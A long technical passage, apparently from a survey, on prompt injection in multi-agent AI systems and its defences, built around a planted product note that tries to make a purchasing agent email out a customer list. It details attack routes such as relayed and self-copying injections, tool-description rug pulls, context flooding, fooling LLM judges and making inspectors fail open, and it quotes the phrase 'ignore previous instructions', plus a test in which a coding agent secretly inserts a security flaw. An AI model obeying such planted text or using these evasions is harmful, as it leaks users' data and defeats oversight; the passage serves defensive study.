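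Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when they all saw the full history. With partial history, an attack stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass the text on. Attacks that did not copy themselves rarely got past two agents in that setting. The lamp note only has to take over the purchasing agent, which has both the customer list and an email tool.

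The researchers also simulated a small town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the injection reached all ten residents in about five turns. This spread depended on tricking the model that rated each memory's importance. Without that trick, the infection died out after about three turns.

Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, used software to put the sending agent's name in front of each message, so the receiving model had correct information about who sent it. The tags alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%. A signature would have made them impossible to forge, but they were already accurate in this test, so it presumably wouldn't have helped much. Combining the tags with a standing instruction never to modify the user's request reduced attack success to 3%. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated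 ones might get through. Both models they tested are now old, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

### Can signing stop a relayed injection?

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report a far larger benefit from knowing the sender. They built a six-agent system to analyse financial filings, with an orchestrator that assigns work to five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 payloads for each, and counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three.

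The attacks fall into four groups: three arrive in user input, four in tool results, four in messages between agents, and three manipulate how the orchestrator coordinates the others. The success rates were:

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Agent messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
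| Text checks at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

With signing, every message between agents carries a signature and a record of the agent that produced it, the task and any earlier contributors. Receivers quarantine unsigned messages. This adds 3 milliseconds per message, and all four defences together add 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow.

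Signing left injection through tool results at 43%, which makes sense because a poisoned filing reaches the retrieval agent before any agent has signed anything. The lamp note likewise reaches the supplier's agent from a web page.

The drop from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls some of the content that agents read, but not the agents. An injected instruction can therefore appear in an agent's message only if that agent wrote it there. The agent signs that message like any other, and the receiver finds a valid signature. Paul and Nandy explain the drop by saying that injected instructions cannot forge signatures. That is true, but no forgery is needed when a genuine agent relays the instruction under its own key.

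There are some ways the figure could still be right:

- The test program may have placed the attack messages directly into the channel without a valid signature. The 2.8% would then measure protection against forged messages, which signatures do provide.
- Receivers may have rejected messages whose provenance record listed an outside document. That would stop relayed injections, but this system exists to process outside documents, so it would also block much of its normal work. The paper does not report how many ordinary tasks the system completed with signing switched on.
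- In one of the four attacks, an injection makes an agent request work from agents outside the permitted path. A record of contributors could plausibly reveal this, even if every signature is valid.

The paper doesn't specify who holds the keys, how the attack messages entered the channel, or what a receiver does with the provenance record after checking the signature, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

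Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Paul and Nandy claim that signing prevents three of the four attacks on agent messages, but do not claim this for the fourth, in which an agent produces so much text that the receiver's own instructions fall out of its context window. That attack succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If it stayed at 28% and the rest fell to zero, the average would be 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. Four attacks with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number, so they must have counted or repeated the defended runs in some way they do not describe. The text checks apply to every message that enters or leaves an agent and include a length limit meant to stop this flooding, yet the attack success rate for agent messages stays at 31%.

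For all four defences combined, the paper states an overall success rate of 4.2%. Weighted by the number of attacks in each group, the rates in its own table average 3.2%:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2

The correction favours the defences, so it doesn't suggest exaggeration. But along with the other discrepancies, it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single cell of the table.

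All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may obey these payloads at quite different rates. A bigger limitation is that Paul and Nandy did not adapt the payloads to signing or the other defences. They revised those that failed against the instructions in the agents' prompts, but then used a fixed set. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. For example, an attacker who learned that receivers discard unsigned messages could stop forging them and instead plant text where an honest agent will copy and sign it, as with the lamp note.

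## Where a message can be inspected and what the inspector sees

A valid signature shows that the supplier's agent sent the quote, but a program has to read the text to find the planted instruction. It can do this at an endpoint, where the text has to be unencrypted anyway, or at a gateway. A gateway is a program between agents and the services they call that decrypts, inspects and forwards messages.

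### How a gateway gets the plaintext

A gateway replaces the purchasing agent's single TLS connection to the supplier with two, one between the agent and the gateway and one between the gateway and the supplier. The gateway decrypts the agent's request and encrypts it again for the supplier, and the reply returns the same way. Network engineers call this terminating TLS, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway.

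The agent has to accept the gateway's certificate. The simplest way is to give the agent the gateway's address instead of the supplier's, so that the gateway can use a certificate in its own name. Alternatively, the gateway can intercept traffic to supplier.example, as in a man-in-the-middle attack, and present its own certificate for that name. The agent will accept this certificate if the company has installed the gateway's certificate authority on the agent's machine.

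Some programs bypass interception. *ShieldNet* (2026), which presents a detector that works on decrypted network traffic, warns that clients such as Claude Desktop may avoid the proxy by using QUIC, a newer transport protocol. ShieldNet therefore forces clients back to an older protocol and routes their traffic through the proxy.

In both arrangements, the agent's certificate check authenticates the gateway. Only the gateway can check the supplier's certificate, and if it doesn't, the agent cannot tell.

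### Four positions

Besides the gateway, a company can put an inspector in the agent's own software, at the point where tool results enter the context window, or just before a tool call runs. These positions overlap because a hook (a small program that the agent's software runs at fixed moments) can check both tool results and planned calls.

| Position | What the inspector can read | What it misses |
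|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Messages from every agent that uses it | Local tools, traffic that takes another route, and usually the user's request |
| Hook in the agent's software | Tool inputs and results, including those of local tools | Agents that run other software |
| Tool-result boundary | Text that is about to reach the model | What the model will do with the text |
| Before a tool call | The planned action, plus any context the software sends along | Harm that needs no tool call, such as bad advice to the user |

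**Hooks.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` hooks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives each hook a JSON description of the event, and the hook can return a decision. A hook can therefore inspect the use of a tool that runs on the same machine and never uses the network. However, an agent with permission to edit files on that machine might also be able to edit the hook's settings.

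**Tool results.** Many tools bring in outside text. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used only the descriptions of MCP tools to predict which ones could pass outside content to a model. Of 105 tools with a plausible path, 96 passed outside content when the researchers ran them. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't make all 96 vulnerable, but an inspector at this boundary would have a lot of text to check.

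Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that lets Claude Code act without asking the user to approve every step. Auto mode inspects both tool results and planned calls. A probe scans tool results before they enter the context window. If a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for the model but still delivers the result.

**Planned calls.** A separate classifier then checks any call that could do real damage before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes tool results and the agent's prose. An injection in a tool result therefore cannot reach the classifier directly. In the lamp example, the classifier would receive a request for a quote on 200 lamps, followed by a call that emails the customer list to an unknown address. It could detect the mismatch without the product note.

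But the classifier can't tell where the agent got a value. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, it can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When its engineers included tool results and the agent's prose, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, where an agent exceeds what the user authorised. When they removed the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The published set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, and overeagerness is a different problem from injection, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

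Microsoft made the opposite choice for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. In a preview feature, the agent consults an outside inspector before each tool call. According to Microsoft's developer guide, the inspector receives the user's message, recent chat, earlier tool outputs, the agent's reason for choosing the tool, and the planned inputs. In the sample request, the user asks for an email to a customer, but the planned call also includes a stranger's address in the bcc field. The inspector can find the customer's address in an earlier tool output, but not the stranger's. If the inspector is a language model, an injection in one of those outputs could influence it too.

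Pangea, a security vendor, notes that Copilot Studio calls its inspector only before a tool runs, so the inspector does not scan the tool's output. The interface also lets the inspector allow or block a whole call, but not remove part of it.

Delegation makes it harder to tell what the user intended. When one agent gives work to a subagent, the subagent receives the instruction as a user message, so any task looks authorised. A2A has a similar problem because it gives requests from other agents the role `ROLE_USER`. Anthropic's classifier checks a task when the first agent delegates it, because the user's own request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the first agent, but at that point it can only add a warning.

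### The quote at the gateway

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, describes a gateway in enough detail to follow the quote through it. It covers only MCP, so suppose that the purchasing company applies the same rules to A2A replies. The supplier's reply then goes through these steps:

1. The gateway decrypts the reply and checks its integrity.
2. It parses the JSON into fields and rejects the reply if the JSON is malformed.
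3. It collects every piece of free text the model might read. The instruction is in the `text` of a part, but the gateway also has to extract the artifact's name, any metadata and any file names.
4. It normalises the text, for example by removing invisible characters and decoding base64, a way to write data as letters and digits. Otherwise an attacker could hide a phrase from the checks by writing it in another form.
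5. It scans for five kinds of content: imitations of the markers that separate a model's instructions from other text, commands such as "ignore previous instructions", passwords and keys, personal data, and links with sensitive-looking data in the address.
6. It applies a verdict and records it.

For MCP traffic, the third step must also cover tool definitions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three fields that agent frameworks copy into the context window word for word: a tool's description, the descriptions inside its input schema, and its response. A gateway that scanned only responses would miss the first two.

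The fourth step partly extends Microsoft's design. The specification requires checking tool definitions for invisible characters and encoded text, but it does not list these checks for responses.

The lamp note might pass the scan for commands, because its request for the customer list can be written in ordinary, polite English. The personal-data check looks for email addresses, so it would probably flag the attacker's address, but it would also flag the salesperson's address in a legitimate quote. Since the specification's default is to block flagged responses, the company would have to change that setting or lose a lot of legitimate quotes.

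The gateway could reach any of five verdicts:

- Allow. The gateway forwards the quote unchanged.
- Redact. The specification calls this `SANITIZE`, and the gateway replaces each match with a marker. Redacting the attacker's address would leave the instruction without a destination, though the attacker could spell the address in a way that the pattern doesn't match. Redaction also invalidates the supplier's signature, so the gateway has to check the signature first, and later recipients have to trust the gateway about the result.
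- Flag. Under the specification's `LOG` setting, the gateway delivers the text and records the threat for investigators. The warning that Claude Code's probe adds could prevent the harm, but only if the model heeds it.
- Hold for a person. The specification provides this for calls to tools that the company has marked as sensitive, but not for responses. The approval function receives the agent's ID, the tool's name and the inputs. An approver could therefore notice the outside address when the purchasing agent tries to send the email.
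- Block. The quote doesn't reach the agent.

After a block, the agent's next step depends on the error it receives. Posta (2026) explains in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* that clients often drop the connection when a gateway returns a bare HTTP error, while an MCP error lets the agent try something else. Claude Code returns a denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

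### Streams, attachments and changed descriptions

MCP and A2A can both deliver a reply in pieces. A gateway that checks each piece separately may miss an instruction split across two. It can scan each piece together with the end of the previous one, but may still miss an instruction whose parts are further apart. The safest option is to hold back the reply until it is complete, which takes memory and removes the speed advantage of streaming. If the gateway forwards pieces as they arrive, it can't recall them if it later finds a problem. Microsoft's specification passes a response to the scanner as a single item and has no rules for streamed replies.

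Attachments are even harder to inspect. If the supplier sends a catalogue as a PDF, the gateway must extract the text the same way the buyer's software does. If the file contains pictures, the gateway also needs to recognise any words in them, and a model that reads images may make out words the gateway missed. If an A2A part contains only a link to a file, the file's owner can change the file after the gateway checks it and before the agent opens it.

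Existing products seem to have neglected this area. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences for MCP with 49 kinds of attack. None of the 13 covered the delivery of binary files or the poisoning of communication between agents. The researchers judged coverage from each product's design without testing it, so a product credited with covering an attack might still fail to stop it.

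A company may check a tool's description when it installs the tool, but the server can change the description afterwards. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers for this by comparing tool definitions across two calls in the same session and reporting any difference that the server had not announced.

Microsoft's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and another of its schema, then compares them with new hashes the next time it scans the tool. The specification's section on fingerprints treats any change as critical, but its section on "schema drift" gives a changed description the lowest severity, `INFO`. An operator who read only the critical alerts from the schema-drift component would miss an injected instruction added to a description.

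A matching hash also doesn't show that a tool is safe. The description may have contained an injection from the start, or the server may have changed the tool's code without changing the description. The benchmark in *ShieldNet* consists of attacks of the second kind, which is why its detector examines network activity.

### What happens when the inspector fails

An inspector can crash, run out of memory or take too long. The system fails open if it then lets messages through uninspected, and fails closed if it holds them back. When it fails closed, a broken inspector can stop all the purchasing agent's work.

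Microsoft's specification says that every component must fail closed. If the gateway has an error while it checks a call or a response, it refuses the call or blocks the response. Two entries in the specification's own table don't fit this rule:

- If the gateway cannot reach a database of known software vulnerabilities, it returns an empty list. The specification calls this failing closed, but a program that reads an empty list would conclude that there are no known vulnerabilities.
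- If the drift detector has no earlier snapshot of a server's tools, it stores the current one as the baseline and reports no change. A company that lost its snapshots could thus adopt a poisoned description as the new baseline.

By default, Copilot Studio agents fail open, running the tool if the inspector does not respond within one second. Administrators can choose to block the tool instead, according to Microsoft's setup guide. An attacker might exploit the default because the request to the inspector includes earlier tool outputs, and a very long output might slow the inspector enough to miss the deadline.

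Claude Code also usually lets an action proceed when a hook crashes. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks an action by ending with exit code 2, while other error codes do not block it. A crash usually produces one of those other codes. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the action when the hook fails.

A company can use different settings for different actions. The lamp company might let its agent look up stock levels during an inspector outage but hold all outgoing email.

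### When the gateway and the service read a message differently

Inspection also fails when the gateway approves one reading of a message and the receiving service acts on another. MCP's July 2026 revision requires clients to repeat the tool's name in a header. Posta points out that a gateway that reads only the header can approve a harmless tool while the body names a dangerous one. The revision requires servers that read the body to check that the two names match, but a gateway that relies on this check has no protection if the server skips it. Posta writes on the blog of agentgateway, an open-source gateway that does check the body, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the problem is real for any proxy that never reads the body.

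A gateway that reads the message body can still misread it. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes such a flaw in Envoy AI Gateway. Field names in MCP messages are case-sensitive, but Envoy's software ignored case. If a message contained two fields whose names differed only in capitalisation, the gateway could choose the wrong one and forward a request rewritten around it. A checker in front of the gateway might therefore approve one tool while the service ran another. The developers fixed this in version 0.6.0, and the advisory rates the severity as low.

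Guan (2026) looked for such gaps in agentgateway and published the results in August as *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*. The study describes three:

- Agentgateway can translate an MCP tool call into an ordinary web request for an older service. In early versions, a value that belonged in one field could alter other parts of the request, such as its path or headers. Another researcher had found this flaw in agentgateway and three other gateways. Version 0.12.0 fixed it in agentgateway by encoding the values and restricting which headers a call could set.
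- To save memory, the gateway gave its security rules only the first part of a long request, but it forwarded the whole request. The rules had no signal that anything was missing. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that asks for the full body gets an error if the body is too long.
- In older versions of MCP, a client can continue an earlier session. Guan opened a session with a restricted service and continued it through a route with looser rules. The gateway applied the looser rules but sent the call to the restricted service. Version 1.4.0 rejects such requests.

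The second fix requires care in writing the rules. A "deny" rule blocks a request when its condition is true, so it blocks nothing if it ends in an error. Guan repeats the project's advice to use "allow" or "require" rules where an error must block the request.

MCP's July 2026 revision has no protocol sessions, so the third flaw can't occur there, but the other two still can. Guan's study covers one project, so it doesn't show how common these flaws are. Guan worked with the project's developers, and the foundation that hosts the project published the study. The translation flaw was probably an easy mistake to make, since four gateways written in different languages had it.

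Guan's partial-inspection test used requests, but a gateway that scanned only the start of long replies would have the same weakness. The attacker could put the instruction at the end of a very long product note. Rebuilding each message from the part the gateway checked would keep unchecked text out, but would also cut off legitimate quotes. Rebuilding is also risky if the gateway misreads the message, as Envoy did.

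### What decryption in the middle costs

A gateway holds the keys to its connections and has access to the plaintext of every message that passes through it. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can read the traffic of every agent that uses it, and may also obtain the gateway's credentials for other services. Without the gateway, the attacker would have to break into the agents or their suppliers one at a time.

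GCVE's advisory *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes an example of this concentrated risk in Kuadrant's MCP gateway. The gateway protected an internal route with a single shared value, and the default value was in the gateway's source code. Anyone who could reach the route and supply the right value could send requests to any service registered behind the gateway, without the usual session and permission checks.

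Logging creates another copy of sensitive data. Microsoft's specification requires the gateway to record the inputs of every tool call, including those it refuses. If the purchasing agent tried to email the customer list and the gateway blocked the call, the list would still end up in the audit log.

How much confidentiality a company loses depends on who runs the gateway. If the lamp company runs its own, another program reads the supplier's quote, but that program belongs to the company the quote was sent to. If a security vendor runs the gateway, a third company can read both sides of the conversation. The outside inspectors in Copilot Studio raise the same concern, even though they don't terminate the agent's TLS connections. Microsoft also warns that a provider may store the data in another region.

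Inspecting messages at the endpoint avoids the extra decryption at a gateway, but the company has to install and update an inspector for every agent. Endpoint inspection is probably the better choice for a company with one purchasing agent. A gateway is easier to manage for a company with hundreds of agents from different vendors, some of which may not support hooks.

### Is agent security a networking problem?

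Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue for enforcement in the network in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*. Their argument is roughly:

1. Text can manipulate a model, so a defence that depends on the agent's own model is open to manipulation too.
2. Enforcement should therefore happen outside the agent, at a point that all its traffic has to pass through.
3. Network engineers have built such points for decades, with central policies and permissions that are off by default.
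4. So the network is the natural place to enforce security rules for agents.

One proposal is to give each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that allows, redacts or blocks each outgoing message and tool call, or asks the user. A control plane that the agents cannot change sends rules to the sidecars. Each sidecar applies fixed rules where the answer is clear and sends harder cases to a "semantic engine", which takes into account what the data is, who will receive it and what the user wanted.

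Network designers might object that this conflicts with the end-to-end argument, a 1984 principle that a function belongs at the endpoints if only they can perform it completely and correctly. Tran and colleagues reply that an agent fails this test because a manipulated agent can't reliably stop its own leaks. This is convincing if "agent" means the model, but the endpoint also contains ordinary software, which a planted sentence can't manipulate. Rostamzadeh and colleagues prefer to put many checks in this software because it has access to the tool schemas, the planned action and the state of the system, and can stop a call before it runs. Claude Code's classifier is also separate from the agent's reasoning but isn't a network device. The first two steps therefore support independent enforcement better than they support putting it in the network.

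The more serious objection is that a network device doesn't know the user's task. An email containing the customer list may look the same whether it is a leak or something a sales manager asked for. The functions in Microsoft's specification receive the agent's ID, the tool's name and the content, but not the user's request.

Tran and colleagues accept much of this. They write that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from oversharing with an approved one, so they add the semantic engine. They also admit that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies to that engine. The software around the model could send the user's original messages directly, as Claude Code does for its classifier. That would make false context harder to supply, but the sidecar would depend on the endpoint's cooperation.

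Their proposal has not been tested in experiments, and so far it covers only what an agent sends. They expect incoming messages to be much harder, because a hostile sender can avoid channels that allow inspection or give false information about the content. They suggest that senders attach verifiable labels agreed in advance. Even an honest supplier might mislabel the lamp quote, for the same reason that it can't easily keep an exact provenance record. The sidecar might stop the customer list from leaving, but the purchasing agent would still read the note.

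## How detectors recognise injected instructions

An inspector has to recognise the planted note as an injection to keep it from reaching the purchasing agent. Ordinary text contains many instructions, and an agent needs to follow some of them, so developers have to decide which ones a detector should flag before they choose a method.

### What counts as an injection

The simplest rule is to flag any text that contains an instruction. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing detectors for more or less doing this. In its example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool that returns suggestions such as "use active voice for clarity". These are instructions, but the assistant called the tool to get them.

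Jia and colleagues instead compare each input x with the higher-priority instruction s that sets the task. For a tool result, s is the user's request. They sort inputs into three classes:

- Misaligned: x contains an instruction that attempts to override the task in s.
- Aligned: x contains an instruction that is consistent with the task in s.
- Non-instruction: x neither reinforces nor contradicts s. Most plain information belongs here.

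An input is an injection only if it is misaligned with the user's task, so the correct label depends on the task as well as the text. The lamp note is misaligned because the user wanted a price and the note contains a request for the customer list.

The definition works well for a help page. If the purchasing agent is placing an order and reads "click New Order, then enter the delivery address", the instruction is aligned. If the agent only wants a price, the same instruction is irrelevant, but it still isn't an attempt to override anything.

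A genuine request from a colleague is harder to classify. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and in one email an honest colleague asks her, not the agent, to "please send the customer list to our new mailing firm". An attacker could send the same sentence, so a detector that reads only the text can't separate the two cases. It would also need to know who sent the email and what that person is allowed to request. Even then, "injection" and "clean" are both poor labels, because the agent should report the request without carrying it out.

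A security article may quote an attack in order to describe it. A detector of malicious intent should pass the article because its author isn't giving the instruction, but a detector of risk should perhaps flag it because a weak model might obey the quotation anyway. Developers have to choose which of these to detect, and detectors built for different choices will disagree about the article even when both work as designed.

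Some attacks also stay within the task. A web page could tell AI assistants to recommend the DL-4 over every other lamp. If the user asked for a recommendation, the agent still does its job, but the attacker picks the answer. It isn't clear which of the three classes this case belongs to, although calling it an injection seems reasonable.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a form of words, usually as a regular expression, which is a compact notation for text patterns. For example:

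`(email|send|forward)\b.{0,40}\bcustomer (list|data)`

This matches "email", "send" or "forward" followed within about 40 characters by "customer list" or "customer data". A detector typically tries many such patterns, gives each match a severity, and flags the text if the combined severity is high enough.

The rule above catches "email your customer list to this address" but misses "share the names of everyone who buys from you". It also wrongly matches the company policy "never send the customer list to outsiders". Rules are fast, though, and an investigator can see exactly which one matched.

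In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the pattern rules of his own open-source detector on three public collections of attacks. They caught 64.0% of 200 attacks from one academic benchmark, 55.2% of 5,968 from the Garak vulnerability scanner, and 85.2% of 2,108 from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect injections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections without such keywords. The collections contained only attacks, so the results don't measure false alarms.

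One way to catch reworded attacks is to look for near matches. Munirathinam adapted a method that biologists use to find similar stretches in two genetic sequences, so that a text can match a known attack despite synonyms and inserted words. He measured the effect with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low. On one public dataset, near matching raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378, which is still poor. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts that contain attack-like words.

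### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of rules that somebody wrote. It processes a message in three steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens and, if the text is long, cuts it into overlapping windows.
2. A small language model converts each window into a single number f(x), called a logit. A higher logit means the text looks more like an injection.
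3. The program flags the text if the logit is above a threshold.

The logit f(x) corresponds to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))), so a logit of 0 means 50%. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text.

Such classifiers can be very small by current standards. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters. Classifiers handle rewording better than rules do, because training adjusts them to many phrasings. But Munirathinam notes that they raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection itself, the same problem as with the security article.

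A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction. If the attacks in its training data come mostly from forums and the harmless examples from news sites, it may learn to recognise forum text instead of attacks.

Jia and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on tool results in eight subject areas, where some of the harmless results contained helpful instructions. It raised almost no false alarms but missed between 70% and 100% of the injections, depending on the area. It may have missed some of them because a classifier trained to spot blatant attacks is unlikely to flag a polite request.

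Their own detector, AlignSentinel, takes the task into account by reading a language model's attention values. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. For each token i in the tool result and token j in the user's request, AlignSentinel collects the attention values from every part of the model into a list zᵢⱼ. In the simpler of its two versions, it then averages the lists:

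z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here |x| and |s| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. A small classifier uses the average to choose one of the three classes. This works because the tokens of a misaligned input usually attend less to the user's request. The other version processes each list before averaging, which preserves more detail. On tool results, its average false-positive rate and average share of missed injections were both at most 3% with three language models.

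AlignSentinel needs access to a model's internal values, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't get. They could run a small open model just for detection. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o generated the benchmark and AlignSentinel was trained on part of it, although the test used different simulated agents from the training. Detectors that do well on their developers' own synthetic data can fail on other data. Munirathinam's detector, which looks for sudden changes of writing style within a document, had an F1 of 1.000 on his synthetic test set and 0.000 on 50 newly generated business documents. AlignSentinel transferred well to tool results in another group's benchmark, so it is probably less fragile than Munirathinam's detector.

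### A language model as judge

A developer can describe injections to a general-purpose model and ask it whether a message contains one, instead of training a classifier. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of systems with several agents, includes two judges built this way. Both use GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model.

The single-message monitor works as follows:

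1. Whenever an agent writes a message or requests a tool call, the framework sends that one item to the judge, along with the agent's name and a list of warning signs.
2. The judge returns a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation.
3. If the score is at or above a threshold, normally 0.5, the framework deletes the message or refuses the tool call.

The guardian agent uses the same scoring but also receives everything the monitored agent has written so far. Neither judge gets a separate statement of the user's task. For indirect injection, the warning signs include commands inside tool results and "imperative language", which most help pages also contain.

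If the purchasing agent tried to email the customer list, the single-message monitor would receive only that call, while the guardian could compare it with the agent's earlier request for a price on 200 lamps.

In the published tests, this history made no measurable difference. When one coding agent had secret orders to insert a security flaw, each judge reduced the attack success rate from 72% to 12%. When two agents each contributed a harmless-looking half of a flaw, attacks succeeded 30% of the time without a defence, 30% with the monitor and 34% with the guardian. Hagag and colleagues did not report tests of either judge on indirect injection, so these figures don't show how well the judges would handle the lamp note.

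At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless coding tasks, though the agents usually recovered by trying again. Raising the threshold removed these false alarms but increased the single compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

A judge that receives the user's task can apply the three-class definition directly. For example, it can check whether the instruction in the product note serves the request "get a quote for 200 lamps". Claude Code's classifier already has the user's messages, but a gateway usually doesn't. AlignSentinel's results suggest that giving a detector the task helps, but AlignSentinel differs from the other detectors in several ways, so the results don't isolate the task's effect.

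As with Copilot Studio's inspector, the suspect text can influence the judge. The lamp note could include a claim that the company's security team had already approved it, for instance. Restricting the judge to returning a score limits the damage, since it then can't send an email, but the attacker only needs to get it to return a low score.

### Known-answer tests

The methods so far look for signs of an injection in the text. A known-answer test instead tries the text on a model and checks whether the model gets distracted:

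1. The software picks a secret random string, such as K7QX.
2. It instructs a test model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the text under inspection.
3. If the reply contains K7QX, the text passes. If it doesn't, the software flags the text, because something in it diverted the model.

The test model has no tools, so it does no harm if it obeys the lamp note. The developer also doesn't have to anticipate how an attacker will phrase an injection.

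However, an attacker might find wording that lets the test model repeat the string but still diverts the purchasing agent. *DataSentinel* (2025) treats this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Training alternates between two steps. One searches for an injection z that gets past the test model while still misleading the main model. The other adjusts the test model's parameters θ so that it loses the string when it reads z but repeats it after clean text. In simplified form, the objective is:

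min over θ of [ L_clean(θ) + max over z of L_injected(θ, z) ]

L_clean is the penalty for failing to repeat the string when the text is clean, and L_injected is the penalty for repeating it when the text contains an injection. Training thus deliberately makes the test model easier to distract.

In its own tests, *DataSentinel* had a false-positive rate near zero and missed at most 7% of injections. The ordinary known-answer test had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of software-optimised injections. These tests assumed that the injected task differs from the user's task, so they do not cover a note that only biases a lamp recommendation.

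Helpful instructions can also divert the test model from its task. When Jia and colleagues included such instructions in harmless tool results, DataSentinel wrongly flagged 46% and 48% of the results in two of the eight subject areas, and at most 6% in the other six. Two of the AlignSentinel researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain these errors.

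### Removing the suspect passage

If a detector flags the whole quote, the company loses the price along with the note. Some methods therefore try to delete only the injected passage. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) outlines this approach, in which a detector pinpoints the suspect segments and a sanitiser removes them before the text enters the context window. In a simple version, the software would split the quote into sentences, score each one, delete those above a threshold and join the rest.

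With the lamp quote, this would ideally leave "200 lamps at 18 euros each" and an innocent description of the lamp. But part of the instruction may survive if the detector deletes too little, and if it deletes too much, the buyer may not learn that the lamps come only in boxes of ten. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several sentences that each look harmless.

The timing of removal matters because text that enters the context window normally stays there, and the model reads it again at every later step. Wen and colleagues looked at four-step tasks on a standard agent benchmark, with no defence. Attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Repeated exposure is one plausible reason for the decline. Another is that a late injection leaves the agent fewer steps to carry it out.

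ORBIT includes a more drastic method, in which a second model without tools summarises each tool result and the agent receives only the summary. The second model is instructed to keep plain facts such as numbers and to describe any embedded command neutrally. This method doesn't require locating the injection, but summaries lose information. In the coding tests, agents solved 9.2 percentage points fewer problems with this defence. The second model could also include the injected instruction in its summary by mistake.

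### A benchmark from live websites

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in the tests above, or had a model write them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, mostly used injections found on real websites. The team comes from Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, and from Purdue and Rutgers universities. They built the benchmark in these steps:

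1. They collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had marked the page as suspicious. This gave about 1.09 million pages without duplicates.
2. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The team kept the 58,036 pages with at least four of the six votes.
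3. Other models rewrote the text around each injection to remove private information and left the injection itself unchanged.
4. The team made two versions of each page, one with the injection and one without.
5. They converted both versions into four views and discarded pairs that failed their checks.

Agents commonly read a page in four views: HTML (the page's source code), Markdown (plain text with light formatting), an accessibility tree (the outline browsers prepare for screen readers) and a screenshot.

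The resulting dataset contains 38,675 pairs. Of these, 32,187 contain injections from live sites, and the other 6,488 reuse injections from the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark. The team kept 9,175 pairs for testing and used the rest for training.

The two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, so a detector cannot tell them apart by recognising forums or checkout pages. It also has to let through the harmless instructions, such as button labels, that appear in both versions.

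### Training on pairs

Chen and colleagues used the training pairs to build BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. Let x⁺ be the page with the injection, x⁻ the same page without it, and f the classifier's logit. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

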